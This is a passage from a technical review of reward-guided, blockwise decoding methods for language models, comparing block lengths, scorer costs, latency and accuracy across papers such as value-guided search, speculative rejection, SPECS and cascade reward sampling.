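The compute budget also matters. With a small budget, g = 1 was usually the safer choice, and larger values caught up as the budget grew. With a large budget, the strong model did better with g = 2 and a 7-billion-parameter scorer than with g = 1 and the small scorer, but the larger scorer gave low accuracy when the budget was small. Using the saved computation for more alternatives per step helped less. In that case, g = 1 with K = 2 tended to do best at low and medium budgets, and all the settings converged at very high ones.

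The evidence on how difficulty affects the best g is mixed. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues found that the largest g that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of g = 1 fell as problems got harder. On the hardest levels, it was often only 1 or 2 when the budget was low. But on AIME, a set of 90 much harder competition problems, all three pairs tended to do better with g above 1 at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from a wider search, or that the process reward model is less reliable on them. The two findings are compatible because the first is clearest at low budgets and the second appears only at higher ones. Together, they show that harder problems do not always need more checks.

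### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so blocks of 16 tokens would mean hundreds of choices per response. Wang and colleagues tested much longer blocks on one such model, a DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters, using the scorer described earlier. They used 30 questions from each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

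With a budget of N generations, their method, value-guided search, keeps N/2 partial responses, draws two new blocks for each, and uses the scorer to select N/2 of the extended responses. Wang and colleagues call this a beam width of 2 because they count the continuations of each partial response, whereas W in the previous sections counts the partial responses. They split larger budgets among several independent searches. At the end, they take a weighted vote over the answers from all finished responses, with each response's weight equal to its score.

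With blocks of 4,096 tokens and a budget of 256 generations, the model answered 45.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary majority vote among 256 unguided responses. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% as 64, but the results table gives 256.) Using the same scorer only to weight the votes of 256 unguided responses raised accuracy to 43.2%. Weighting the votes therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the 6-point gain, and choosing among blocks accounts for the other 2.5, or about three questions out of 120.

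The benefit also depended on the scorer. With two 7-billion-parameter process reward models trained on shorter solutions, guided search beat the weighted vote by only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues think that long reasoning differs too much from the text those models were trained on.

The small scorer could guide larger base models, though less reliably. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% with guided search and 50.5% with an ordinary majority vote, each with 128 generations. For a 14-billion-parameter model with 64 generations, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%. On the 2025 AIME, guided search lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues recommend training a new scorer on text from a similarly capable model.

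To find the best block length, Wang and colleagues tried values from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, with a beam width of 2. At all three budgets, 4,096 tokens did best, and accuracy fell as blocks got shorter. At that length, a response has at most four blocks, and a guided response of average length has about three. The agreement between budgets is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were tested on the same 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues had also used the 2024 AIME to choose which version of the scorer to keep.

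The experiments also varied beam width. When the width equals N, the search keeps a single partial response and becomes blockwise best-of-n. A width of 2 did better at all five budgets, possibly because all the candidates on a single path share the same opening.

But a single path also produces only one response, so there is nothing to vote on. When Wang and colleagues chose the highest-scoring response instead of taking a final vote, guided search no longer beat selection among complete responses. The missing vote may therefore explain much of the single path's disadvantage, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how often the scorer discards a good opening. Guided search may also lose its advantage on open-ended tasks such as writing, where responses have no short final answers to count as votes.

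A control experiment shows that the scorer's choices mattered. Wang and colleagues kept the same search and final vote but picked the blocks at random. Accuracy was lower across the budgets they tried. When searches used the scorer about half the time, accuracy was roughly in between.

Guided responses were also shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793 for the unguided model. Up to half of the unguided responses hit the length limit, often before giving an answer. The scorer had learned to predict unfinished responses as a separate class, so some of the gain may come from avoiding responses that never reach a conclusion. Blocks of a few thousand tokens are well suited to avoiding them, because repetition and dead ends are easier to recognise over a long stretch than in a single sentence.

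### Steps of a search agent

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, March 2026) applied value-guided search to a more capable system, an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The agent's base model is GLM 4.5 Air, which the team trained further with reinforcement learning.

A block here is one whole step of the agent, such as a search query, a summary of its earlier work or the final answer. At each step, the model drafts two candidates, and a scorer built on a 4-billion-parameter model estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct answer. The program keeps the higher-scoring candidate, so each search is blockwise best-of-2 with a single path and blocks of varying length. The program runs 17 searches in parallel and combines their answers with a weighted vote.

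The team tested this on 230 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which ask for a person, place or other entity that fits several clues. Accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 59.6% for a single unguided attempt. As with long reasoning, a weighted vote did better than choosing the highest-scoring answer.

Most of this rise could come from making 17 attempts. A closely related model, trained on two tasks instead of one, improved from 58.5% to 69.5% without a scorer. It made 20 unguided attempts, read its own answers and wrote a final one. The difference between 70.4% and 69.5% is only two questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether longer or shorter blocks would work better, because the team always drew two candidates and used one step per block.

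### The best lengths compared

The best block lengths range from 16 to 4,096 tokens, but they seem more alike when measured by the number of choices per response. The best setting had about two choices in the PaLM 2 dialogue test, four to eight on general instructions, four with the strong mathematics model and about three in long reasoning. The Gemma 2 dialogue test was an exception, with about 15, but its best block length was also the shortest one tried.

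| Task and base model | Response length | Block lengths tried | Best length | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, PaLM 2-XXS | about two blocks | up to 32 tokens | 32 tokens | KL bound |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, Gemma 2 (2B) | up to 256 tokens | 16, 64 and 256 tokens | 16 tokens | number of candidates |
| General instructions, Gemma 2 (2B) | up to 128 tokens | 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 tokens | 16 or 32 tokens | number of candidates |
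| Mathematics (MATH-500), three models | up to 12 steps for the strong model | checks every 1 to 4 steps | 3 steps for the strong model, 2 for the middle one, 1 for the weak one | computation |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5B) | about 11,000 tokens, at most 16,384 | 16 to 16,384 tokens | 4,096 tokens | number of generations |
| Document search (BrowseComp-Plus), GLM 4.5 Air after further training | up to 200 agent steps | one agent step | no comparison | no comparison |

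## What does each block length cost?

Block length affects how often the scorer runs, how much text it processes, and how long the user waits for the first words. It hardly changes how much text the base model generates.

### Scorer calls and tokens

If we ignore the prompt for now, a response of T tokens takes ⌈T/B⌉ rounds, each with n candidate blocks of B tokens. The base model generates about nT tokens regardless of block length, and the program makes n⌈T/B⌉ scorer calls.

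How much text the scorer reads in those calls depends on caching. A language model can store its intermediate results for every token it has read in a KV cache (short for key-value cache), and later continue from that point without rereading. If the program keeps the scorer's cache for the accepted text, the scorer reads only the new blocks, or nT tokens in all. Without a cache, it rereads the whole response so far for every candidate. Round k then takes nkB tokens, and if B divides T the total is

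$$\sum_{k=1}^{T/B} n k B = \frac{nT}{2}\left(\frac{T}{B} + 1\right)$$

For T = 128 and n = 4, the base model generates about 512 tokens in every row of this table:

| Block length B | Scorer calls | Tokens read without caching | Tokens read with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 33,024 | 512 |
| 16 | 32 | 2,304 | 512 |
| 32 | 16 | 1,280 | 512 |
| 128 | 4 | 512 | 512 |

A long prompt widens the gap because a scorer without a cache reprocesses the prompt on every call. A 500-token prompt adds 16,000 tokens at B = 16 but 2,000 at B = 128. Long responses widen the gap much more. For a 16,384-token response and n = 4, a scorer without a cache processes about 34 million tokens at B = 16 and 164,000 at B = 4,096, while a scorer with a cache processes 65,536 in both cases. Methods with variable block lengths have no such formula, so the next section gives measured call counts for cascade reward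 sampling.

The computation per token depends on the size of the model. If the scorer is as large as the base model, reading 512 tokens takes about as much computation as generating them, so the scorer doubles the total even with caching. A scorer with 1.5 billion parameters adds about 11% to the computation of a 14-billion-parameter base model. Without caching, a scorer of the base model's size would use 4.5 times as much computation as generation at B = 16, and 64.5 times as much at B = 1.

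*KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation further by having the scorer reuse the base model's cache. The scorer is the base model with a small set of extra weights. To score a candidate, the program adds a question mark after it and compares the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign as the next token. In the worked example, this scorer would process 32 tokens instead of 512 at B = 16.

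On mathematics problems, the method's scorer generally matched or beat one that had the same training data but reread the full text. It used up to 5,000 times less computation per call and was 15 to 37 times faster. The largest reduction in computation applies to texts of about 5,000 tokens, and an ordinary scorer with a cache would achieve much of it. The method also ties the scorer to one base model, so developers are less free to change one without retraining the other.

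### Memory and batching

The base model's KV cache takes up memory for every token of every candidate. By the end of best-of-4, it holds four separate responses, or 512 tokens. If the software lets candidates share the accepted text, blockwise decoding needs only one copy of that text plus the four current blocks. For B = 16, that is at most 112 + 64 = 176 tokens.

When a model generates several candidates at once, the time taken grows more slowly than the number of tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) generating a single response spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for other candidates in little extra time. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical solutions one step at a time. A step took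 0.39 seconds with one candidate, 0.94 seconds with 16 (2.4 times as long) and 5.88 seconds with 256. The advantage is smaller on a busy server, because other users' requests could have used the spare capacity.

Candidates that finish early save tokens but not necessarily time. If four complete responses have 60, 70, 80 and 128 tokens, the base model generates 338 tokens instead of the 512 it would generate if all four had 128, but the program still waits 128 decoding steps for the longest one. When blocks have a fixed token count, candidates finish at different lengths only in rounds where one reaches the end token, but when blocks end at a full stop or a blank line, this happens in almost every round.

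### Waiting time

The base model can't start the next block until the program has chosen the current one, so every boundary adds a pause. The program can score all n candidates of a round together, so there are T/B pauses rather than one per scorer call. Suppose one decoding step for all four candidates takes 20 milliseconds and scoring a round takes 50 milliseconds. These figures are invented, but they show how the two delays trade off in a 128-token response.

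| Block length B | Time to first text (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 8.96 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 2.96 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 128 | 2.61 | 2.61 |

Blocks of 16 tokens take 13% longer in total than best-of-n but show the first text seven times sooner. Single-token blocks more than triple the total time. The best block length depends on the ratio of the two delays. Longer blocks work better when the scorer is slow, and a scorer without a cache gets slower as the response grows.

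According to Mudgal and colleagues, the method's two main advantages over best-of-n are that it needs fewer candidates and shows the first text sooner. They give the example of an essay, for which they say the wait under best-of-n "would not be tolerated". At the speeds assumed above, a user would wait 30 seconds for the first word of a 1,500-token essay with best-of-n, and 0.37 seconds with blocks of 16 tokens.

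The program can show text this early only because it never revises a block it has kept. VGB may delete text that the user has already seen, and a search with several beams can safely show only the opening that all its beams share. Early text is of little use when the user needs only a final answer, as in mathematics or document search. Total time then matters more, so long blocks are at less of a disadvantage.

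### Stopping weak responses early

VG-Search, described in the previous section, generates less text by sampling alternatives for only part of each response. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* instead starts many separate responses and abandons the weak ones before they are finished.

The method makes use of memory that best-of-n leaves empty. Each response's cache grows with its length, so a GPU with room for 120 complete responses has room for thousands of openings. Speculative rejection starts with a batch that large and proceeds as follows:

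1. Generate all the responses in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
2. Score every partial response with an ordinary reward model.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α, for example half, which frees their memory.
4. Repeat until all the remaining responses are finished, and return the one with the highest reward.

The available memory therefore determines when the scorer intervenes. Unlike blockwise best-of-n, the method never draws new continuations of a good opening, so each surviving response is a single complete sample from the base model. As with best-of-n, starting with N responses can make any given response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. This limits the KL divergence to log N, or 8.5 nats for N = 5,000.

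One example in the paper suggests how many tokens early stopping could save. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 1,000 responses to a prompt asking how to hack into a bank account. Stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual best response did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. This threshold isn't available during generation, so in practice the program drops a fixed fraction of responses and sometimes loses the best one.

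With the same Llama family and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because best-of-n ran on a standard software library while speculative rejection ran on a purpose-built system. GPT-4 Turbo also compared responses from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120, using three base models. On average, it preferred speculative rejection to best-of-120 66.2% of the time and best-of-3,840 to best-of-120 62.9% of the time. For one of the three models, Mistral 7B, best-of-3,840 did better than speculative rejection (76.1% against 69.4%).

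The reward gain was smaller for a chat-tuned Llama model, whose shorter responses left less time for rejection rounds. The method is designed to replace best-of-n sampling when n is very large. Four candidates usually fit easily in memory, so the program would not need to drop any. The method also shows no text until the end, so users lose the main advantage of short blocks.

### Drafting blocks with a smaller model

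A small draft model can also save time by generating the candidate blocks, so that the large base model only has to check them. Checking is faster than generating because a model can process all the tokens of a block in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up ordinary generation, uses the same idea.

The difficulty is that the draft model has a different distribution over text. Geuter and colleagues correct for this in a method called guided speculative inference. The draft model π_draft writes n candidate steps z₁ to zₙ, each ending at a blank line. The program then adjusts each reward r_i:

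$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i \mid x, y^t)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(z_i \mid x, y^t)}$$

It picks candidate i with a probability proportional to e^{r̃_i/β}. This is soft best-of-n with a correction for who wrote the text: candidates that the draft model writes too often lose weight, and those it writes too seldom gain weight. As n grows, the result approaches the base model's distribution reweighted by e^{r/β}. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the temperature used here.)

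If the chosen step has an adjusted reward below 0.5, the program discards all the drafts and the base model writes n new candidates. In one solution, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5. The process reward model gave this step 0.998, but the adjusted reward was only 0.148, so the program rejected it and the base model wrote 5.4186 instead. With β = 0.05, the difference between the two rewards means that the base model was about 24 million times less likely than the draft model to write the rejected step. The adjustment can also make the program reject a correct step because the base model would have worded it differently.

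For a single step without the fallback, Geuter and colleagues proved that the divergence from the ideal distribution is at most ε if

$$n \ge \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\, e^{2/\beta} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{draft}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{draft}}(z)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The quantity χ² is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the draft model misses more of what the base model would write. It averaged 1.5 for one pair of models and 3.9 for another, but exceeded 100 at some steps. With β = 1, χ² = 2 and ε = 0.1, the theorem asks for about 200 candidates. At the β = 0.05 of the experiments, it asks for more than 10¹⁸, so the guarantee says nothing about the results. Geuter and colleagues themselves advise against using the bound to choose settings.

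They tested the method on five sets of reasoning problems. In the larger pair of models, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one. The times below are the average time per step multiplied by the average number of steps.

| Who writes the candidates | n | Seconds per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 13.7 | 67.5% |
| Base model | 4 | 20.7 | 68.9% |
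| Base model | 16 | 45.1 | 69.4% |
| Draft model, with fallback | 4 | 15.0 | 65.2% |
| Draft model, with fallback | 16 | 33.3 | 66.9% |

At equal n, drafting takes 26% to 28% less time but lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 3.7 points. It has no advantage at equal time, since a single response from the base model was both faster and more accurate than drafting with 4 or 16 candidates.

Drafting looked better with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With n = 4, it took 4.6 seconds and reached 59.5%, between the base model with one candidate (3.6 seconds, 58.2%) and with four (5.8 seconds, 61.3%). The time saving disappeared as n grew. With 256 candidates, a step took almost as long with drafting as without it, and drafted solutions had more steps, so drafting was about 15% slower overall. A likely reason is that the scorer, which had 7 billion parameters, has to read every candidate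 whichever model writes it. Geuter and colleagues expect larger gains with a smaller scorer.

### Starting with the large model

*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same adjusted reward to choose a block but a different rule to decide which model generates the candidates. The large model generates the first candidates, and the program switches to the draft model once a candidate's reward passes a threshold, usually between 0.7 and 0.9.

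This order is based on an experiment in which the large model wrote the first eight steps of each solution. The draft model then finished the solution correctly almost as often as the large model when the process reward model rated those steps highly, but almost never when it rated them poorly. Switching after only four steps reduced accuracy more, even for highly rated solutions. A variant that started with the draft model was about as accurate as SPECS but slower, because it spent time on drafts it then discarded. On MATH500 with n = 4, it took 13.0 seconds per problem, compared with 9.8 for SPECS.

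SPECS also has a guarantee for a whole response of H blocks. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its divergence from the ideal distribution is at most

$$\frac{H\, C^2\, e^{2R/\beta}}{n^{3/2}}$$

where R is the highest reward and C measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for a block can be. The proof assumes a scorer that gives exact soft values and a random number of candidates per round. Longer blocks reduce H, but they can increase C exponentially, because the probability ratio for a block is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The χ² in the previous theorem behaves similarly. If tokens were independent and χ² + 1 were 1.02 for a single token, it would be 1.4 for 16 tokens and 12.6 for 128. Very long drafts are therefore hard to correct, while very short ones need frequent checks by the large model. Neither paper tested where the balance lies.

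The measured speed depended heavily on the models. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SPECS was at least as accurate as beam search with the large model, and was faster in eight of nine comparisons. On the 40 competition problems of AMC23, both methods solved 68.3% with n = 16, but SPECS took 28.8 seconds per problem and beam search took 35.0. Cemri and colleagues give the largest reduction in time as about 18%, although their table includes one of 26%. They chose the settings for AMC23 on the test problems themselves, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

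With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, SPECS was slower than beam search in all nine comparisons, by up to 47%. The large model still wrote 78% to 98% of the steps, so drafting with the small model could save little time. SPECS was more accurate in most of these comparisons, which suggests that its benefit came from better selection rather than speed.

Some of the speed also came from running the large model's check and the scorer at the same time, so each round took only as long as the slower of the two. Cemri and colleagues also had to change the source code of vLLM, the software they used, to avoid rereading the whole response at every block. Their method needs the probabilities of existing tokens, and vLLM switched off caching of earlier text whenever a program requested them.

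### Using several draft models

A draft model that seldom writes what the base model would write makes the correction unreliable. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, proposed spreading the candidates over several draft models. In the version they recommend, the program picks candidate z_i with a probability proportional to

$$e^{r_i/\beta}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i)}{\psi(z_i)}$$

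where ψ is the average of the probabilities that the draft models give to the candidate. Suppose the base model writes a certain step with probability 0.1, a mathematics model with probability 0.001 and a programming model with probability 0.1. If the mathematics model happens to draft it, dividing by that model's probability alone gives a ratio of 100, and the step would probably win whatever its reward. Dividing by the average gives a ratio of 2.

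The bound on the divergence from the ideal distribution is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\, e^{2R/\beta}}{n}\right)$$

with χ² now comparing the base model with the average ψ. Rowan and Khisti proved that no other valid weighting gives a smaller bound of this kind when each draft model supplies equally many candidates. The theorem requires only that at least one draft model can write any given step. In practice every language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the benefit lies in a smaller χ² rather than in meeting that condition.

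The experiment compared drafting with three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, tuned for mathematics, general instructions and programming, with drafting with the mathematics model alone, at the same total number of candidates. Averaged over seven values of n from 3 to 192, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 45.3% with three models and 45.1% with one. On MATH-500 it was 85.9% with three and 87.4% with one. Each test used only 100 problems, so neither difference is meaningful. The extra probability calculations made each step 3% to 10% slower. The method is meant to protect against a draft model that is poorly matched to the base model, but the experiment did not include one. The single draft model was already well matched.

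## How does cascade reward sampling decide where to cut?

Cascade reward sampling (CARDS) ends a block when the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, so block length varies. It keeps the first candidate that scores well enough instead of comparing several. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, and published a revised version at the COLM conference in 2025. They wanted to steer with an ordinary outcome reward model and avoid training a value function. They argue that such a model scores unfinished text accurately if the text stops in the right place.

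### Cutting where the next token is uncertain

If 𝒱 is the base model's vocabulary, the next-token entropy after the first t tokens is

$$H(x, y^t) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^t)\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^t)$$

If one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, the entropy is 0.2 nats. If 20 tokens are equally likely, it is 3.0. The program ends the block as soon as the entropy reaches a threshold τ_u, which Li and colleagues set to 3.0 for a Llama model and 2.0 for a Mistral model. The check adds almost no computation because the base model has already computed the probabilities. A block also ends if it reaches a maximum length, for example 32 tokens, before the entropy reaches the threshold.

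Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with a reply that offers help. The first two blocks, with a bar at each cut, are

"I will help you to take care of this. | Please provide the |"

The first cut comes after a full stop, where the next sentence could begin in many ways. The second comes after "the", where the text could go on to ask for a name, an order number or a photo. The rule cuts where the text is hard to predict, which is only sometimes at a grammatical boundary. Li and colleagues call the blocks semantically complete, although "Please provide the" is not complete in the ordinary sense. They use the term because they expect a model to be confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain at the start of the next.

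Cutting at uncertain points also makes the candidates for the next block more varied. If 20 first tokens are equally likely, two candidates begin with the same token only 5% of the time. A fixed cut might fall in the middle of a word or stock phrase, where one token could have a probability of 0.95, and two candidates would then begin with the same token about 90% of the time.

A higher threshold merges short blocks into longer ones, so the developer still controls the average block length, and entropy determines only where the cuts fall. Li and colleagues advise adjusting the threshold until each response has 5 to 10 blocks, or 13 to 26 tokens per block for their 128-token responses. This is close to the 16 to 32 tokens that worked best in the fixed-length experiments with Gemma 2.

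### Accepting the first good candidate

CARDS draws one candidate, scores the text so far with that candidate attached, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y^t) - \tau_r(t)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

Here t is the length of the text including the candidate, τ_r(t) is a reward threshold and β is a temperature. After a rejection, the program draws a new candidate from the same starting point, possibly of a different length. If the threshold is 7 and β is 0.7, its value in the main experiments, the program accepts every candidate that scores 7 or more, about 49% of those that score 6.5, and about 12% of those that score 5.5.

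The threshold rises as the response grows:

$$\tau_r(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{T}\,(r^{*} - r_0), \qquad r_0 = (1-\alpha)\, r(x) + \alpha\, r^{*}$$

T is the full response length, r* is the developer's target reward, and r(x) is the reward model's score for the prompt alone. With α = 0.5, r* = 8.5 and a prompt that scores 4.5, the threshold starts at 6.5, reaches 7.5 halfway through the response and ends at 8.5. It rises because longer text tends to score higher. It starts above the prompt's score because Li and colleagues consider the first few blocks especially important for the quality of the whole response.

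The acceptance rule comes from rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The target is the base model's distribution reweighted by e^{r/β}. An exact sampler would accept each candidate with probability e^{r/β} divided by the maximum of e^{r/β}. That maximum is unknown, so CARDS uses e^{τ_r/β} instead, which makes the method practical but no longer exact. CARDS always accepts a candidate whose reward is above the threshold τ_r, so an excellent block is no more likely to be accepted than one that barely qualifies.

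Only a strict version with β = 0, which rejects everything below the threshold, guarantees the minimum reward that Li and colleagues claim for the threshold. With β = 0.7 and a goal of 8.5, the Llama model's average reward was 8.30. The next table shows how β affected the Llama results at that goal. Each base-model call generates one token.

| β | Average reward | Base-model calls per response | Scorer calls per response |
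|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 9.01 | 1,090 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 7.85 | 1,805 | 67 |
| 0.4 | 8.32 | 1,033 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 8.71 | 744 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 7.86 | 720 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 3.50 | 1,083 | 112 |

The strict rule earned 0.3 points more reward than the probabilistic rule at β = 0.7 but needed 46% more base-model calls, so Li and colleagues recommend the probabilistic rule with β between 0.5 and 0.8. Other results are hard to explain. The rule at β = 0.1 is nearly strict, yet it earned 1.2 points less reward than the strict rule and needed two thirds more base-model calls. A high β makes the program accept weak candidates more often, which should bring the average reward closer to the unsteered model's 5.80. At β = 2, however, the average reward was far lower, and the program scored more candidates. The acceptance rule alone does not predict these results, so some other part of the program probably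 affected them.

### Are the scores accurate at the cuts?

Li and colleagues tested their central claim on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. They cut the responses into blocks and checked how often the Llama reward model scored the preferred response higher when given only some of the blocks. They also measured the correlation between the scores of partial and complete responses.

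| Text scored | Accuracy, entropy cuts | Accuracy, fixed cuts | Correlation, entropy cuts | Correlation, fixed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 65.6% | 50.5% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Half of the blocks | 67.5% | 52.6% | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| All but the last block | 67.9% | 53.3% | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Entropy cuts have a large advantage on both measures, but the accuracy with fixed cuts is suspiciously low. With fixed cuts, the reward model did little better than guessing even when only the last block was missing. The reward model that Xie and colleagues tested on the same dataset was more accurate after only 5 tokens. The gap between entropy and fixed cuts was also much smaller when Li and colleagues repeated the test on UltraFeedback with another reward model. Accuracy there was 68.4% with entropy cuts and 62.1% with fixed cuts when the reward model saw half of the blocks, and 69.6% and 66.7%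 when only the last block was missing.

Some of the advantage may come from length, since longer prefixes are easier to score. Li and colleagues do not report how many tokens the first blocks contained. By Cheshmi and colleagues' square-root formula, a first block that makes up a tenth to a fifth of the response would have a correlation of 0.32 to 0.45. A correlation of 0.89 would require a block that makes up 79% of the response. Real scores need not follow the formula, and pooling prompts raises both correlations. Still, a fair test of where to cut would compare prefixes of equal length.

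Li and colleagues conclude from these results that the reward model's score approximates the value function at an entropy cut, but their tests don't establish this. The correlation test uses only one ending per response, whereas the value function averages over all possible endings. The match also can't be exact, because they found that the average score rises with length, while the Bellman identity implies that the average value stays constant as the base model adds tokens. The rising threshold compensates for some of this drift.

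The theory also has a gap. The derivation of the block-level target requires the soft value, but Li and colleagues define the value function as the plain expected reward. The two can differ considerably when rewards vary by several points and β is 0.7.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, a paper on training language models, takes another approach to the scoring problem. It trains a reward model on short, semantically complete segments instead of relying on one trained for complete responses.

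### Model calls and time

Li and colleagues measured the cost of 128-token responses to HH-RLHF prompts. They compared CARDS with best-of-20, with TreeBoN and with ARGS, a token-level search that scores the 40 most likely tokens at every position. These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Base-model calls per response | Scorer calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
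|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Token-level search (ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS generated about 6.5 times as much text as a single response, compared with 20 times for best-of-20. It generates less because rejecting a candidate discards only about 21 tokens, while rejecting a complete response discards 128. It also makes fewer scorer calls than token-level search because it doesn't score every possible next token. On the Mistral model, CARDS took 48.4 minutes per 100 responses, and best-of-20 took 236.7.

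How much time CARDS saves over best-of-20 depends on whether the program generates the 20 candidates one at a time or together. Best-of-20 averaged 0.055 seconds per call and CARDS averaged 0.052, which suggests that the best-of-20 candidates ran one after another. If a GPU generated them together, with the 2.4-fold slowdown that Geuter and colleagues measured for 16 candidates, best-of-20 would take about 17 seconds per response, compared with the 45 seconds that CARDS took. Best-of-20 would still use more computation and memory than CARDS.

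TreeBoN is a closer competitor to CARDS because it also discards weak text early. CARDS needed only 3% fewer calls and 21% less time than TreeBoN on the Llama model.

The call counts also give a rough upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model, which Li and colleagues do not report. If a fraction A of the base model's candidates would pass at a given point in the response, the acceptance step can raise a block's probability by at most a factor of 1/A, which adds at most log(1/A) nats to the divergence. With 39 candidates of 21 tokens each, a 128-token response has about six blocks, and CARDS draws six or seven candidates for each. The bound is therefore about 11 nats, compared with 2 nats for best-of-20. CARDS may move the output much further from the base model than best-of-20 does, although the true divergence could be well below the bound.

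### Helpfulness and safety

The next table compares average rewards on HH-RLHF with GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated responses to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | Llama, reward | Llama, GPT-4 rating | Mistral, reward | Mistral, GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.80 | 5.26 | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Token-level search (ARGS) | 7.85 | 5.82 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
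| TreeBoN | 7.89 | 6.05 | 9.46 | 7.58 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

CARDS has the highest score in every column, and Claude 3 also rated it highest on both models. But its lead over TreeBoN is small. On Llama, CARDS leads by 0.41 points, and its score differs by the same amount from that of a run in the β table above, which has the same listed settings and an average reward of 8.71.

The Mistral results show a larger problem. CARDS scored 3 points higher than TreeBoN on the reward model, but GPT-4's rating rose by only 0.07. The reward model that produced these scores was also used to choose the blocks, so a high score may partly reflect its errors. Li and colleagues also scored each model's responses with the other model's reward model. On that test, the Mistral responses averaged 6.14 with CARDS and 6.05 without steering. The gain from steering was therefore only 0.09 points,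 compared with 7.4 on the reward model used for steering, though the two reward models use different scales.

Llama kept more of its gain on the other reward model, where its score rose from 1.58 to 3.89. RAIN, a method in which the base model evaluates its own unfinished text, scored 4.50.

Using a smaller reward model can also remove most of the benefit. With a reward model of 3 billion parameters, CARDS on the Llama model received scores of 5.48 from GPT-4 and 6.26 from Claude 3, compared with 5.26 and 6.49 for the unsteered model. Token-level search with the same reward model did much worse than CARDS, with scores of 3.49 and 4.72.

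In direct comparisons, GPT-4 judged CARDS at least as good as the unsteered Llama model on 99% of prompts. Because ties count as successes, two equally good methods would each score above 50%. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) later reported in *STARS* a rate of 64.5% for CARDS against the same kind of model, using GPT-4o as the judge on 300 prompts. This suggests a much smaller improvement, though differences in the judge and the treatment of ties may explain part of the gap.

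The safety gains were small. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 93% for the Llama model and from 71% to 63% for the Mistral model. On 200 requests from the SafeRLHF dataset, it fell from 96% to 91% for Llama and from 85% to 82% for Mistral. Like best-of-n, CARDS can keep a refusal only if the base model writes one, and the unsteered Llama model had complied with every AdvBench request.

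All the main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and limited answers to 128 new tokens. At 21 tokens per block, a 2,000-token answer would have nearly 100 blocks instead of six, so the program would rely on the scorer far more often. The experiments don't show whether quality would stay the same.

### Full stops instead of entropy

A full stop is a simpler sign that a piece of text is complete. Li and colleagues tested this on the Mistral model by ending each block at a full stop and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

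| Cut | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating | Base-model calls | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
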